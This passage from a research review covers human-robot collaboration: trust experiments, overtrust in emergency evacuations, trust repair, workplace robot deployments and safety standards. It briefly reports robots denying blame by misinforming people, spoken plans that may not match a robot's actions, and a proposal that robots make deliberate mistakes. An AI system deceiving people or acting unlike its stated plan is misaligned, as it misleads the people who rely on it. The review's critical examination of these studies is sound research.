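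When the teams then worked with a real robot arm, the cross-trained ones had 71% more concurrent motion and 41% less human idle time. People in these teams also trusted their robot more and thought it performed better. Some of the gain may come from the robot having more information, and not from the person understanding the robot better. Swapping roles gives the robot a demonstration, whereas a reward indicates only whether the person liked its last action. A comparison with people who demonstrate the robot's part without swapping roles could separate the two explanations.

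Cross-training teaches the robot to follow the person's preference, even when a better strategy is available. In *Human–Robot Mutual Adaptation in Collaborative Tasks* (2017), Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa tested the table-turning robot that estimates how willing its partner is to change direction. In an online experiment with 69 people, this robot led more of them to the better direction than a cross-trained robot did, and people trusted it about as much. However, they were choosing directions on a screen, where changing your mind is easier than it is halfway through a doorway with a heavy table.

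### Letting the robot assign the work

Prediction also matters in deciding who does which job. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (2014), Matthew Gombolay and colleagues had 24 people work in teams with a human assistant and a robot. The participant assigned all the tasks in one condition, and the robot assigned them all in another. In a third, participants chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest.

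The teams worked fastest when the robot assigned all the tasks, and people preferred to let it. In the experiments with a robot arm, people gave up speed to keep control. Letting a robot set the schedule means giving up a different kind of control, because workers still decide how to do each job. Scheduling several workers is also a tedious problem that software solves well. The participants knew that speed was the aim, and a worker who cares about variety or learning a new skill might judge the same schedule differently.

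In later experiments, reported in *Computational Design of Mixed-Initiative Human–Robot Teaming That Considers Human Factors*, Gombolay and colleagues (2017) found that people knew less about what their team was doing when the robot made more of the scheduling decisions. Planning the work had apparently kept them informed. The loss makes little difference as long as the schedule holds, and people may not notice it. But if the robot breaks down, somebody has to reassign its work without knowing what is finished. People could take over the scheduling from time to time to stay in practice, but the team would lose some speed whenever they did.

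### Telling people the plan

A robot can reveal its intentions through signals as well as movement. Grushko, Vysocký and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Mutual Understanding for Human-Robot Collaboration*, use devices that convey the robot's planned path through touch. They argue that when a job varies a lot, a worker who doesn't know the plan feels anxious each time the arm changes course and comes closer. Touch signals could help a worker who is looking at a screw instead of the robot.

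Adding signals to a robot does not always help, because a signal can attract attention without showing people what the robot will do next. In a fetch-and-deliver experiment, people noticed a flashing light on a robotic assistant, but the light did not improve the team's timing, and it lowered people's ratings and their awareness of the situation.

Speech can be more specific. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, the table-turning robot could either tell its partner which way to turn or explain why it was turning that way. Commands were the most effective way to get people to adopt the better direction, and people kept trusting the robot. Explanations worked less well because many people doubted they were true. This result casts doubt on model reconciliation's assumption that people believe the facts a robot gives them.

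Robots that run on language models can describe a plan in ordinary words and answer questions about it. This makes communication easier, but the description may not match what the robot does, because the part of the software that produces the sentence may not be the part that moves the arm. If the robot says "I'll take the blue cup" and reaches for the green one, the person could have predicted the movement better by watching the arm. A test of spoken plans should therefore include some that turn out to be wrong and measure how quickly people notice.

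### Stepping in before a mistake

In the tea experiment, the robot always fetched the right cup. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how people correct a robot that can make mistakes, in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Sixty people each watched a robot arm put 64 coloured shapes into holes and pushed it towards the right hole whenever they thought it needed correcting. The arm headed for the right hole 75% of the time for half of the participants and 25% of the time for the rest. Each half was split into three groups of ten, which saw the arm move in a legible, direct or deliberately misleading way. Participants believed that the robot was learning from their corrections, but it was following a script.

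The researchers found no evidence that legible motion helped people spot mistakes sooner or correct them more accurately. This may be because people stepped in late. With legible or direct motion, only 4% to 16% of the path remained, on average, when they intervened, and by then the goal is clear on almost any path. In the experiment on legible shared control by Liu and colleagues (2026), people had their hands on the joystick from the start, so they could use early information that is of little use to a supervisor who prefers to wait and see.

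Wang and colleagues also report that people corrected the better robot about a second earlier than the worse one. They had expected the opposite, because they thought people would trust a good robot and give it more time. They attribute the result to people holding a competent robot to a higher standard. Their statistical tests treated each correction as independent, although each group had only ten people, so the evidence is weaker than the test results suggest.

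More seriously, the paper's figures for missed mistakes are inconsistent. It reports that people failed to correct 11.3% of the worse robot's mistakes and only 2.8% of the better robot's. The worse robot was heading for a mistake in 48 of its 64 actions. Missing 11.3% of those would leave about 5 mistakes among 21 uncorrected actions, or 26%, but the paper reports 4.1%. For the better robot, the same calculation gives 1%, but the paper reports 7.1%.

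The numbers roughly agree if this part of the analysis swapped the two robots' labels. People would then have missed more of the better robot's mistakes, as the researchers originally predicted, and the finding that they corrected it too often would also be reversed. The same mix-up could affect the timing result. Checking this requires the raw data. The answer affects robot design, because Wang and colleagues suggest that a competent robot might make occasional harmless mistakes on purpose, so that people correct it less often when it is right. If people already overlook too many of a good robot's mistakes, following that advice would make the problem worse.

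## Experiments on trust: what raises it, what breaks it, and when it is misplaced

If people overlook more mistakes by a good robot than by a bad one, trust is probably the reason. Researchers have measured trust in robots since the 1990s, usually with questionnaires, and there are now enough results for several meta-analyses.

### What the pooled studies show

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, found 29 studies published between 1996 and 2010. Ten papers had usable correlations and 11 had usable experimental comparisons. The experimental effects are differences in trust between two groups, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

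| Influence on trust | Average correlation (studies) | Average experimental effect (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| The robot, overall | 0.24 (8) | 0.67 (8) |
| The robot's performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| The robot's attributes, such as personality and human likeness | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| The person | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |
| The environment, including team and task | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |

Hancock and colleagues concluded that performance, which includes reliability and false alarms, affects trust most. The two experiments on it agree closely, with effects of 0.71 and 0.74. The five correlational studies disagree much more, with an average correlation of 0.34 and a reported variance of 0.43. If all five correlations were between 0 and 1, their variance could be at most about 0.22, so unless the reported figure is a misprint, at least one study found a negative link between performance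 and trust. The published confidence interval, 0.25 to 0.43, excludes zero only because it takes little account of this disagreement, and a fairer interval would include it.

The average for the person is even less informative, because it combines just two experiments, with effects of 0.01 and −0.88. If the average of −0.02 is weighted by sample size, about 195 of the 202 participants must have been in the first experiment. Hancock and colleagues warned against concluding that people's characteristics don't matter, because so few studies had looked at them. *Evolving Trust in Robots*, the 2021 update, supported their caution, finding significant influences in all three categories: the person, the robot and the context.

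A newer review, *A Meta-Analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, sorts studies by the kind of risk that people faced. It recommends improving robots' performance where users are unsure of their reliability. The advice is sensible, but the statistics behind it are weak. A model that compared the kinds of risk with one another gave no significant results. Only a second model, which treated each kind separately, gave any. One kind of risk can have a detectable effect when another does not, even if the two effects are about the same size.

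Hancock and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit of their 2011 review. Nearly all its studies measured trust once, by asking people after a single interaction. In the review, more trust also counts as a larger effect, whether or not the robot deserved it. Finding out whether people trust a robot too much requires a different kind of experiment.

### A fire alarm and an unreliable guide

*In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), a Georgia Tech Research Institute paper by Paul Robinette and colleagues, describes an experiment with a staged fire. Forty-two volunteers, most of them students, each followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. They did not know the purpose of the study or that a hidden researcher was controlling the robot. In some cases, the robot led them into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before taking them to the right one.

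While each volunteer was in the meeting room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the robot, lit up and pointing towards an unmarked exit at the back of the building. The door they had used to enter the building had exit signs.

According to *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half had just seen it perform badly. The researchers then tried harsher variations. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the meeting room and an experimenter said that it had broken down. In another, it directed people during the emergency towards a dark room blocked by furniture, and some still went. Robinette said in a radio interview, WUSF's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016), that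 37 of the 42 volunteers overall followed the robot, two stayed beside it and three went to the front door. The five who did not follow it must have been among the 16 people outside the main experiment.

### Was it trust?

The researchers suggested that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. One of them, Alan Wagner, also thinks people believe that robots "know more about the world than they really do". *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (Wagner, Borenstein and Howard, 2018) returns to this idea and discusses self-driving cars.

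But the volunteers may have been deferring to the experimenters rather than to the robot. The experimenters had introduced it, and volunteers in a university building could reasonably assume that nobody would let them come to harm. Someone who suspected a drill might have followed the robot because that seemed to be the purpose of the study.

The volunteers had an alternative, since they knew the way to the front door, but the smoke was in the hallway they had used to get in. Some might have looked for another way out even without a robot. A comparison group that saw only a printed arrow pointing to the back exit would show how much the robot affected the choice of exit.

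It is also unclear whether following the robot was a mistake. A robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room might still have the fire exits correctly stored, and in the main experiment it pointed to a real exit. Lee and See would call it good functional specificity to trust the robot on one task but not another. The dark, blocked room is a much clearer case of overtrust, but few people faced it, and not all of them obeyed.

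In a later experiment, *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm during a study with 112 people, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% went with it. This supports the 2016 finding that people will follow a robot in an alarm, though the more surprising result in 2016 was that they followed one that had just failed.

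### In a maze, half of them gave up on the robot

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports an earlier computer-based experiment with failing robot guides, which had a different result. People recruited online had to find their way out of two virtual mazes, and before each one they chose whether to use a robot guide. In the first maze, the robot went straight to the exit, wandered for about 90 seconds before finding it, or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight.

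In one experiment, 106 people could earn a $1 bonus that shrank as time passed. In the other, 129 people were asked to act as they would in a real emergency and told they would "survive" only if they got out within 60 seconds. The results below cover the 90 people in each experiment who used the robot in the first maze.

| After the first maze | Used the robot again | Said they trusted it |
|---|---|---|
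| Bonus, good guide | 83% | 80% |
| Bonus, bad guide | 70% | 40% |
| Emergency, good guide | 97% | 90% |
| Emergency, bad guide | 50% | 35% |

In the emergency version, use of the robot fell along with trust in it. In the bonus version, a bad guide halved the share of people who said they trusted the robot, but the difference in use was too small to be statistically significant. Of the 42 people who went back to a bad guide for the second bonus maze, 20 did not say they trusted it. Most of those 20 said they were curious, while others thought a poor guide was better than none.

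It made no difference whether the bad guide eventually found the exit. People may also be slow to recognise that a robot is failing. In a pilot test, a robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some people followed it for more than 15 minutes.

Half the people abandoned a bad robot guide in a virtual emergency, whereas everyone followed one through real smoke. Robinette and colleagues instead compared the virtual result with earlier experiments in which robots made odd requests. In one of these, Maha Salem and colleagues (2015) found that people still did what a robot asked after it had made errors. In another, people followed odd and potentially destructive instructions under certain conditions. Robinette and colleagues suggested that danger had made their own participants more careful, though they noted that the other experiments used real robots.

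The smoke experiment counts against the first suggestion, because the danger seemed more real there and people were less careful. A physical robot that is already pointing the way may be harder to refuse. The maze program also asked people whether they wanted the robot, which gave them a moment to think. In the maze, the robot had already failed at the task it was about to repeat. The experiments differ in all three ways, so any of these could explain the gap.

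### High trust or accurate trust?

The maze experiments needed two measures of trust to show that people sometimes used a robot they did not trust. Salem and colleagues treated compliance with the robot's requests as trust. That measure would count people as trusting a robot even if they returned to a bad guide out of curiosity or obeyed a robot to please a researcher.

Trust is also difficult to measure with questionnaires. In pilot studies, Robinette and colleagues found that some people were unwilling to say they did not trust the robot, because they took this to mean that they actively distrusted it. The researchers added a third answer, that trust had played no part in the decision. Webb and Hunt describe a widely used 14-item scale and a study by Meia Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, who found that people understood some of the words in trust questionnaires differently. For example, asking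 whether a robot is honest makes much less sense to someone who thinks of it as a machine than to someone who thinks of it as a character.

Signals from the body avoid the wording problem and can track trust from moment to moment. Webb and Hunt cite work that links trust to how long people look at a machine and how wide their pupils are. But pupils also widen in dim light and during hard thinking, and a long look at the robot could mean suspicion or interest. Researchers therefore have to check these signals against another measure, usually a questionnaire.

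Even a perfect measure of how much people trust a robot would not show whether they trust it at the right times. Suppose a robot arm would pour 70 out of 100 cups correctly and spill the other 30, usually with some sign beforehand, such as steam on its lens. One group lets 90% of all pours go ahead. Another lets 80% of the good pours go ahead but only 30% of the bad ones.

| | Group that lets nearly everything go ahead | Group that watches for steam |
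|---|---|---|
| Good pours allowed | 63 | 56 |
| Spills allowed | 27 | 9 |
| Total reliance | 90% | 65% |

The first group relies on the robot more and would probably report more trust, but it allows three times as many spills. To tell the groups apart, an experiment has to record what people do on each of several attempts, some that will succeed and some that will fail, so a single choice by a smoky door is not enough.

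### Saying sorry

After a failure, a robot can try to repair trust. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes four common ways to do this with words. An apology expresses regret, a denial puts the blame elsewhere, an explanation gives the reason for the failure, and a promise commits the robot to doing better. Denials are thought to work by misinforming people, so they should not be built into products, but experiments include them for comparison.

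Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert have run several of these experiments. They divide trustworthiness into ability, integrity (honesty) and benevolence (concern for the other person). In a 2021 study described in the University of Michigan's *Robots who goof*, explanations helped perceived integrity the most, and promises helped both perceived integrity and perceived benevolence more than apologies or denials did.

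Studies disagree on whether a robot's apology repairs trust. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three earlier studies in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they did not. In their own experiment, 100 people each experienced three robot failures, and how well an attempt to repair trust worked depended partly on the person's attitude towards robots in general.

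*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that when a robot fails again, trust drops more sharply if the robot had promised to do better than if it had tried a simpler way to repair trust. An apology makes no prediction, so another failure does not prove it false.

### When the errors keep coming

Innovation Toronto's *Three strikes and you are out!* describes a larger experiment in which Esterwood and Robert had 240 people work with a robot that repeatedly made mistakes and responded with one of the four repairs. None of the repairs fully restored people's view of the robot's trustworthiness, particularly its ability and integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises ended up about equally effective, while denials were consistently the worst.

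*When Robots Say No* (2025) makes the fair objection that a robot that keeps failing may leave no time for trust to recover. In the running-count example, it took 18 successes to offset a single failure. A robot that apologises and then makes another mistake almost at once has no successes to support its apology. So the experiment shows that words do not make up for continued failure, but it provides less evidence about a robot that apologises once and then works well for a month.

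*When Robots Say No* describes a simulated evacuation in which fewer people followed the robot if it tried to repair trust straight after its mistake than if it waited until the emergency. Perhaps an apology is most useful when the person is about to decide whether to rely on the robot again. That would also make it dangerous, because someone deciding in a hurry has little chance to check whether the robot has improved.

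In 2025 Esterwood and Robert pooled 22 experiments, with 3,763 participants, that compared robots' attempts to repair trust with making no attempt. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was small. Esterwood called it "so small that it's not practically meaningful" and concluded that the field needs a different approach (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*).

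Whether this is bad news depends on the robot. If an arm that normally works well drops one cup because someone bumped the table, people who stop using it lose its help, and a good explanation could prevent that. If the arm drops every third cup, an apology that restored full trust would do harm. Yet that apology would count as a success in a trust-repair experiment that measures only how far trust recovers. Experiments would be more useful if they measured whether people start relying on the robot again for tasks where it has become dependable and avoid relying on it for tasks where it hasn't.

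### Mistakes and choices

People's response also depends on why the robot failed. *Trust Violations Due to Error or Choice* (2025) compared a partner that let people down by mistake with one that did so by choice. An explanation repaired every dimension of trustworthiness after an error, but only perceived ability after a choice. The results were the same whether the partner was a human or a robot.

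This matters for robots that weigh one goal against another. If Chakraborti and colleagues' rescue robot leaves its partner and goes to search another area, the partner may understand the reason and trust the robot less because of it. A clear explanation makes the robot look competent, but it also confirms that the robot put something else ahead of its partner.

A robot that breaks someone's trust can make matters worse by denying it. In *I Don't Believe You* (2019), 82 people dealt with a robot that broke their trust and then either apologised or denied it. The experiment presented the failure as one of either competence or integrity. People were significantly more likely to retaliate against the robot when the failure concerned integrity and the robot denied it. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denials caused more discomfort than apologies or compensation after both kinds of failure.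 People who tend to trust easily were more receptive to apologies, so an apology may work on some co-workers and not others.

Compensation may work better than any of the four verbal repairs. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025) reports an online experiment in which a robot repeatedly broke people's trust during a shared task. Compensation was the most effective repair, increasing both trust and willingness to work with the robot again. This fits the rest of the evidence, since making up for a loss takes more effort than apologizing. But the robot's response in the experiment was only a message on a screen, and a real arm that dropped a cup would have to be able to clean it up.

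### Does a face or a fluent voice buy undeserved trust?

The 2011 meta-analysis found that, across eight experiments, attributes such as personality and human likeness changed trust by an average of 0.47 standard deviations. This is an uncomfortable result for designers of humanoids. Some attributes may tell people something about what a robot can do, but a friendlier manner does not make it better at handling objects. Esterwood and Robert's 2021 study also found that when a robot looked more human, explanations restored its perceived integrity more easily, and apologies, explanations and denials did more for its perceived benevolence.

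*Overtrusting robots* argues that human likeness invites a different kind of trust than people place in a factory arm. For example, people might expect an arm to repeat a movement accurately, but expect a humanoid to notice that they are in trouble. Studies of whether very humanlike robots put people off do not establish how much people will depend on them. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley* pools 49 such studies with 3,556 participants, but it draws on questionnaires about impressions such as likeability and perceived intelligence, and a person can find a robot unpleasant and still follow it out of a burning building.

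The effect of speech on trust is harder to judge, because robots that converse through language models are new and older experiments mostly used a few scripted sentences. The repair experiments give a rough estimate for scripted speech. They compare a robot that apologises for a mistake with one that makes the same mistake and stays silent, so any difference in trust comes from the words, and on average that difference is small.

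A conversation could have a larger effect. Someone who hears a robot understand a complicated request may conclude that it is generally clever and can therefore carry a full pan of hot oil. This would be the same error as trusting an arm with a wine glass because it can handle bottles, but less justified, since understanding language has almost nothing to do with grip. Webb and Hunt cite related evidence from Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues, who found that what people heard about a chatbot beforehand changed how trustworthy, empathetic and capable they thought it was. Introducing a robot as a friendly assistant might therefore raise trust before it has done anything.

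Fluent speech can also lower trust that is too high. Robinette said after the evacuation study that a robot should be able to tell people when it might not be working properly. An arm at the tea counter could say that its lens has fogged and ask the person to pour this cup themselves. Unlike a general apology, the warning covers only that pour, so the person can still trust the arm to fetch cups. As with spoken plans, the warning helps only if the software that generates the speech can check the camera's state.

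## Robots at work: what is seen in factories, warehouses, hospitals and field operations

Most of the experiments on control, timing and trust paired one person with one robot on a shared task, but few workplace robots are used that way.

### How close do people and robots get?

In the loosest arrangement, people and robots share only a building. Amazon's warehouse robots carry shelves across a floor closed to people, and workers pick items from the shelves at its edge. Technicians who have to go in wear a vest that the robots can detect, so the robots slow down and steer around them, TechCrunch reported in 2019. In a closer arrangement, people and robots take turns in the same space. For example, a worker puts a part in a fixture, presses a button and does something else while a cobot drives in the screws. In the closest arrangement, both work on the same object at once, as when a cobot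 holds a panel steady while a worker fastens it.

Only the last of these needs the moment-to-moment prediction that the tea counter was built to study. To take turns, each side mainly needs to know whose turn it is.

The most common cobot installations are shared workspaces where robot and worker do their tasks one after the other, according to a 2018 position paper from the International Federation of Robotics. Michaelis, Siebert-Evenstone and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative or Simply Uncaged?*, interviewed nine manufacturing experts, who said that in most cobot applications people did little more than press start and stop. Cheon, Schneiders and Skov (2022) studied cobots in Danish industry and used the term "bounded collaboration" because the teamwork people had expected appeared only in a limited form.

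Nine interviews are too few to estimate a percentage, and the robots have improved since, but there is an economic reason to expect the pattern to last. The employer gets two jobs done at once if a cobot works while the person is elsewhere. If both have to attend to the same panel, the employer is paying for both to do one job, so joint work makes sense only where neither could do the job well alone.

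### A factory robot with eyes

Allison Sauppé and Bilge Mutlu (2015), in *The Social Impact of a Robot Co-Worker in Industrial Settings*, observed and interviewed staff at three factories that used Baxter, a two-armed cobot whose screen face showed a pair of eyes that moved with its work. Operators used such cues to understand what the robot was doing, and Sauppé and Mutlu thought this was critical to the operators feeling safe near it. The operators, who worked closest to Baxter, also talked about it as a kind of colleague, while maintenance staff and managers were more inclined to see it as equipment.

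This supports the laboratory work on legible motion, since people on a real production line also looked for signs of what the robot would do next. It doesn't show that the eyes made anyone safer or faster. Baxter was also slow and had springy joints, so operators might have felt just as comfortable beside it if its screen had been blank. Although Baxter was popular with operators, its maker, Rethink Robotics, closed in 2018.

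### One delivery robot, two kinds of ward

The best-known hospital study is *Robots in Organizations* (2008), in which Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi used interviews and observation to study an autonomous delivery robot in one hospital. The robot carried supplies between departments, so it shared corridors with staff and patients but did not help directly with anyone's work.

Staff on the postpartum wards fitted the robot into their routine and grew to like it, but many on the medical wards resented it. Nurses there had sicker patients and little tolerance for interruptions, and the robot arrived and called for attention regardless of what they were doing. Traffic and clutter in the corridors also made it break down more often. One complaint was that the robot kept going when staff would have stepped aside for a patient.

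Because every ward used the same machine, its design alone cannot explain the difference, which is a stronger inference than most field studies allow. But the wards differed in several ways, including their patients, their layout and how much staff gained from the deliveries. The medical wards might have accepted a robot that waited quietly until a nurse was free, or they might have rejected it anyway because of the blocked corridors. To find out, a hospital could change only the robot's announcements, on randomly chosen wards in different months, and compare each ward with and without the change.

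Robots can also reduce teamwork among the people around them. *Shadow Learning* (Beane, 2019) compared conventional surgery with robotic surgery, in which the surgeon operates the instruments from a console. In conventional surgery the surgeon needs a trainee's hands, and the trainee learns by helping. At the console the surgeon can do most of the operation alone, so many trainees mainly watched, a problem that would be missed by evaluating only the surgeon and the robot.

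### Searching rubble

Rescue robots are mostly teleoperated, and the interesting teamwork is among the people. In *Moonlight in Miami*, Burke, Murphy and colleagues (2004) recorded operators during a 16-hour disaster drill and coded what they said. The operators spent more time working out the state of the robot and its surroundings than driving it. They found it hard to relate the view from a camera near the ground to the whole site, so they talked to teammates who could see the rubble. Murphy later recommended two people for each robot.

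The drill differed greatly from the rescue scenario in which Chakraborti and colleagues' robots infer what their partners need. People in the drill struggled to understand where the robot was, and they worked it out by talking. The study covers only one drill with early machines, and better cameras and maps have probably eased the problem since. They are unlikely to have removed it, because a camera inside a collapsed building still shows only what is in front of it.

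### The work of keeping robots working

Somebody on the medical wards had to move the clutter before the robot could pass. Jobs like this turn up wherever researchers watch robots for long enough, but installation plans seldom include them. Fox, Shorey and colleagues (2023) studied people who clean and sort waste alongside automated systems. Their paper, *Patchwork*, uses that word for the human labour that makes up the difference between what such a system is supposed to do and what it does.

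Members of the public also accommodate robots. For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) filmed robots in traffic and among pedestrians. The robots got through largely because people made room for them, often without seeming to give it much thought. A log of the robot's journey would show a clear path, but not that people had cleared it.

Any measure of how well a robot performs should include how much time staff spend helping it and whose time that is. Suppose a delivery robot makes 40 trips a day, each of which saves a porter six minutes, and staff step in on ten of them for three minutes each. The robot saves the porter four hours and takes up half an hour of other people's time, which is still worthwhile overall. But if that half hour falls on nurses while they are giving medicines, they may reasonably want the robot gone.

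Only observation would have found this work, because nobody thought to ask about it. But observation is much worse at establishing how common the work is. Researchers can visit only sites that let them in, and if a company's robot failed in its first month, there is nothing left for them to see. Observers also can't easily tell whether workers trust a robot too much, because if the robot rarely fails, it may take months to see even a handful of failures.

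### How many humanoids have jobs?

Analysts estimate that makers shipped between 19,000 and 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but they disagree much more about what the machines are for. The table uses Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), figures from the research firm IDC that Sellers reports, and TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026). TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) attributes the lowest total to Smart Analytics Global.

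| Estimate | Shipped | Share in working roles | Robots that implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | 13% manufacturing, 5% warehousing | about 4,000 |
| IDC, in Sellers | close to 25,000 | about 30% "real-world work" | about 7,500 |
| Smart Analytics Global, in TechNode | about 19,100 | over 70% "industrial and commercial" | over 13,000 |

Different categories probably explain most of the gap. Selling a robot that will be hired out to dance at a shop opening is a commercial sale, but Counterpoint Research would count the robot under entertainment. Its figure is the most useful one here because it specifies the workplaces, though it excludes a further 19% in service and guidance. Four thousand is small compared with the world's five million industrial robots.

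A humanoid robot shipped to a factory may not do paid work there, and nobody publishes a count of those that do. The share doing paid work is rising from a low base. According to IDC (2026), more than 85% of 2025's humanoids were used for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. IT Brief Australia reports that the American makers Apptronik, Figure AI and Agility Robotics each shipped only tens of units that year, mostly for pilot projects.

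### Checking the company figures

Agility's humanoid, Digit, moves plastic bins called totes. *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, reports nine customer sites and more than 65,000 hours of operation. That is a modest total, equal to about 32 robots working a single shift for one year (2,000 hours each), or about 11 over the nearly three years that Agility says Digit has been in commercial use. Agility's 2025 revenue was also modest, at about $1.8 million, which is less than four of the $500,000 fees that Sellers says employers pay to try Digit.

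Agility also told the US securities regulator that Digit moved about 25,000 totes at the parts maker Schaeffler with roughly 98% accuracy. Companies take a legal risk if they misstate something in such a filing, so the figure deserves more weight than one in a press release. Even so, a 2% error rate means about 500 totes went wrong in some way. If a robot handles one tote a minute, a person would have to fix a problem about every 50 minutes.

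Figure's robots worked at a BMW plant in South Carolina for 11 months and, as Sellers reports, loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for more than 30,000 cars, or about three parts per car. In April 2025, Fortune reported that BMW had described a much smaller operation than Figure's chief executive had, with a single robot working at any one time. The chief executive disputed the story. The claim about speed is harder to dispute because it comes from the customer. A BMW logistics executive told The New York Times that humanoids are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. He did not say how much slower.

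A slow robot can still be useful because it can work nights, but its slowness weakens the case for giving it legs. Carscoops also quotes Ben Armstrong of MIT, who thinks simpler automation can do many of these repetitive jobs more cheaply, and reports that General Motors is trying stationary cobots with arms and hands.

Hardly any of these robots work as teammates with people. Every Digit model before the newest had to work behind a physical barrier, and some of the Chinese robots that Counterpoint Research describes work in unstaffed pharmacies. In both settings, the robots do not have to coordinate with human coworkers.

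### Stopping without falling over

Agility announced its humanoid Digit 5 in September 2026 and described it as able to work near people without a barrier. When someone comes round the corner, the robot can kneel into a seated position, move aside or stand still. Agility's technology chief, quoted by Tangermann, said the response depends on what sort of human presence the robot detects. It also uses lights and sounds to signal before it moves.

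A robot arm bolted to a bench is simple to stop because it stays in place once its controller cuts the power and brakes lock its joints, but a humanoid without power falls down. Engineers distinguish a category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once, from a category 1 stop, which keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest. The humanoid Digit uses a category 1 stop. Its motors stay on until it can halt gently without toppling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

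Some simple physics shows what that involves. Treat the robot as a weight balanced on a stick, with its centre of mass at height h. To come to rest from a walking speed v, it has to put a foot down ahead of its centre of mass by at least

d = v √(h/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With h at 0.9 metres and a speed of 1 metre a second, d is 30 centimetres. So a robot that gets the order to stop in mid-stride has to take another step first, and it takes that step towards whatever is in front of it. If it stood still and its controller failed, a lean of one degree would grow to about ten degrees in 0.9 seconds. Once the robot is sitting, it can switch its motors off safely.

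A robot that sits down is easy for people nearby to read, unlike the arm at the tea counter. It is harder to read when it gets up, and the lights and sounds are presumably there to help with that. If someone walks past every two minutes and the robot needs 20 seconds to sit and rise, it loses a sixth of its working day. Managers would then be tempted to keep people out of its way, with a painted line in place of the old barrier.

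Nobody outside the company has yet reported on how Digit 5 behaves in a customer's building. The kneeling appears in a promotional video. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, says the robot will ship in 2027, and Agility also plans a hand-held device that lets a manager stop it. The company's goal is "cooperative" safety, meaning that the robot can work close to people. This is less than "collaborative" work, a term that Melonee Wise, then an Agility executive, reserved in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* for a person and a robot touching the same piece at the same time. Claims Journal notes that legged machines remain less predictable near people than wheeled ones.

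### The operator out of sight

Some robots that seem to work alone are controlled or helped by a person. When Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried NEO, a home humanoid made by 1X, in October 2025, an employee in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything she saw it do. Fetching a bottle of water took more than a minute. 1X planned to let its staff guide customers' robots through chores that the software couldn't yet manage. In Japan, robots restock drinks in convenience stores while workers in Manila monitor them and take over when a robot drops a can. Rest of World reported in 2025 that each worker watched about 50 robots, which needed help about 4% of the time. Warehouse companies use a similar arrangement, in which a remote worker selects a parcel on a screen when a robot arm's software can't determine which one to pick. These arrangements alternate between supervisory control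 and teleoperation, and they work well for restocking drinks. In a home, they complicate trust. Someone who has watched NEO load a dishwasher may have learned what its operator can do, and so misjudge how well the software will do the same job alone. People also need to know when a stranger is looking through the robot's cameras.

### Pilots and uncrewed wingmen

Air forces are trying out crewed aircraft that direct uncrewed ones. In October 2025 the pilot of an F-22 fighter over Nevada used a tablet to command an MQ-20 drone, according to the drone's maker, General Atomics. A fighter pilot has no attention to spare for steering a second aircraft, so the pilot has to assign it a task and let its software fly. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that military thinking should follow this shift from control to command. They draw on mission command, in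 which a leader states an operation's purpose, limits and desired outcome and trusts subordinates to decide how to achieve it. They point out that the Australian forces' doctrine makes such trust depend on competence at the assigned task, which is close to Lee and See's functional specificity. Their argument is conceptual, and the scenario they use to illustrate it is invented. A demonstration flight does not test the argument either, because its planners choose what goes wrong. A commander most needs to know how a subordinate will behave when the plan fails, and human officers learn that about each other over years of training together.

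### What the safety standard requires

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. ISO (2025) published a revised second part, on complete installations, in February. It replaces the 2011 edition and incorporates most of a separate 2016 specification for cobots. It also drops the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative. The safety of an installation depends on what the arm is holding as well as on the arm itself. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the first part, on the robot itself, now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few.

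The standard covers three ways for people and robots to work without a fence between them. In hand-guided control, the person moves the robot by hand. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance to the nearest person, and the robot has to stop before they can touch. In power and force limiting, contact may happen, but it must not hurt the person.

For separation, the required distance S has roughly this form:

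S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z

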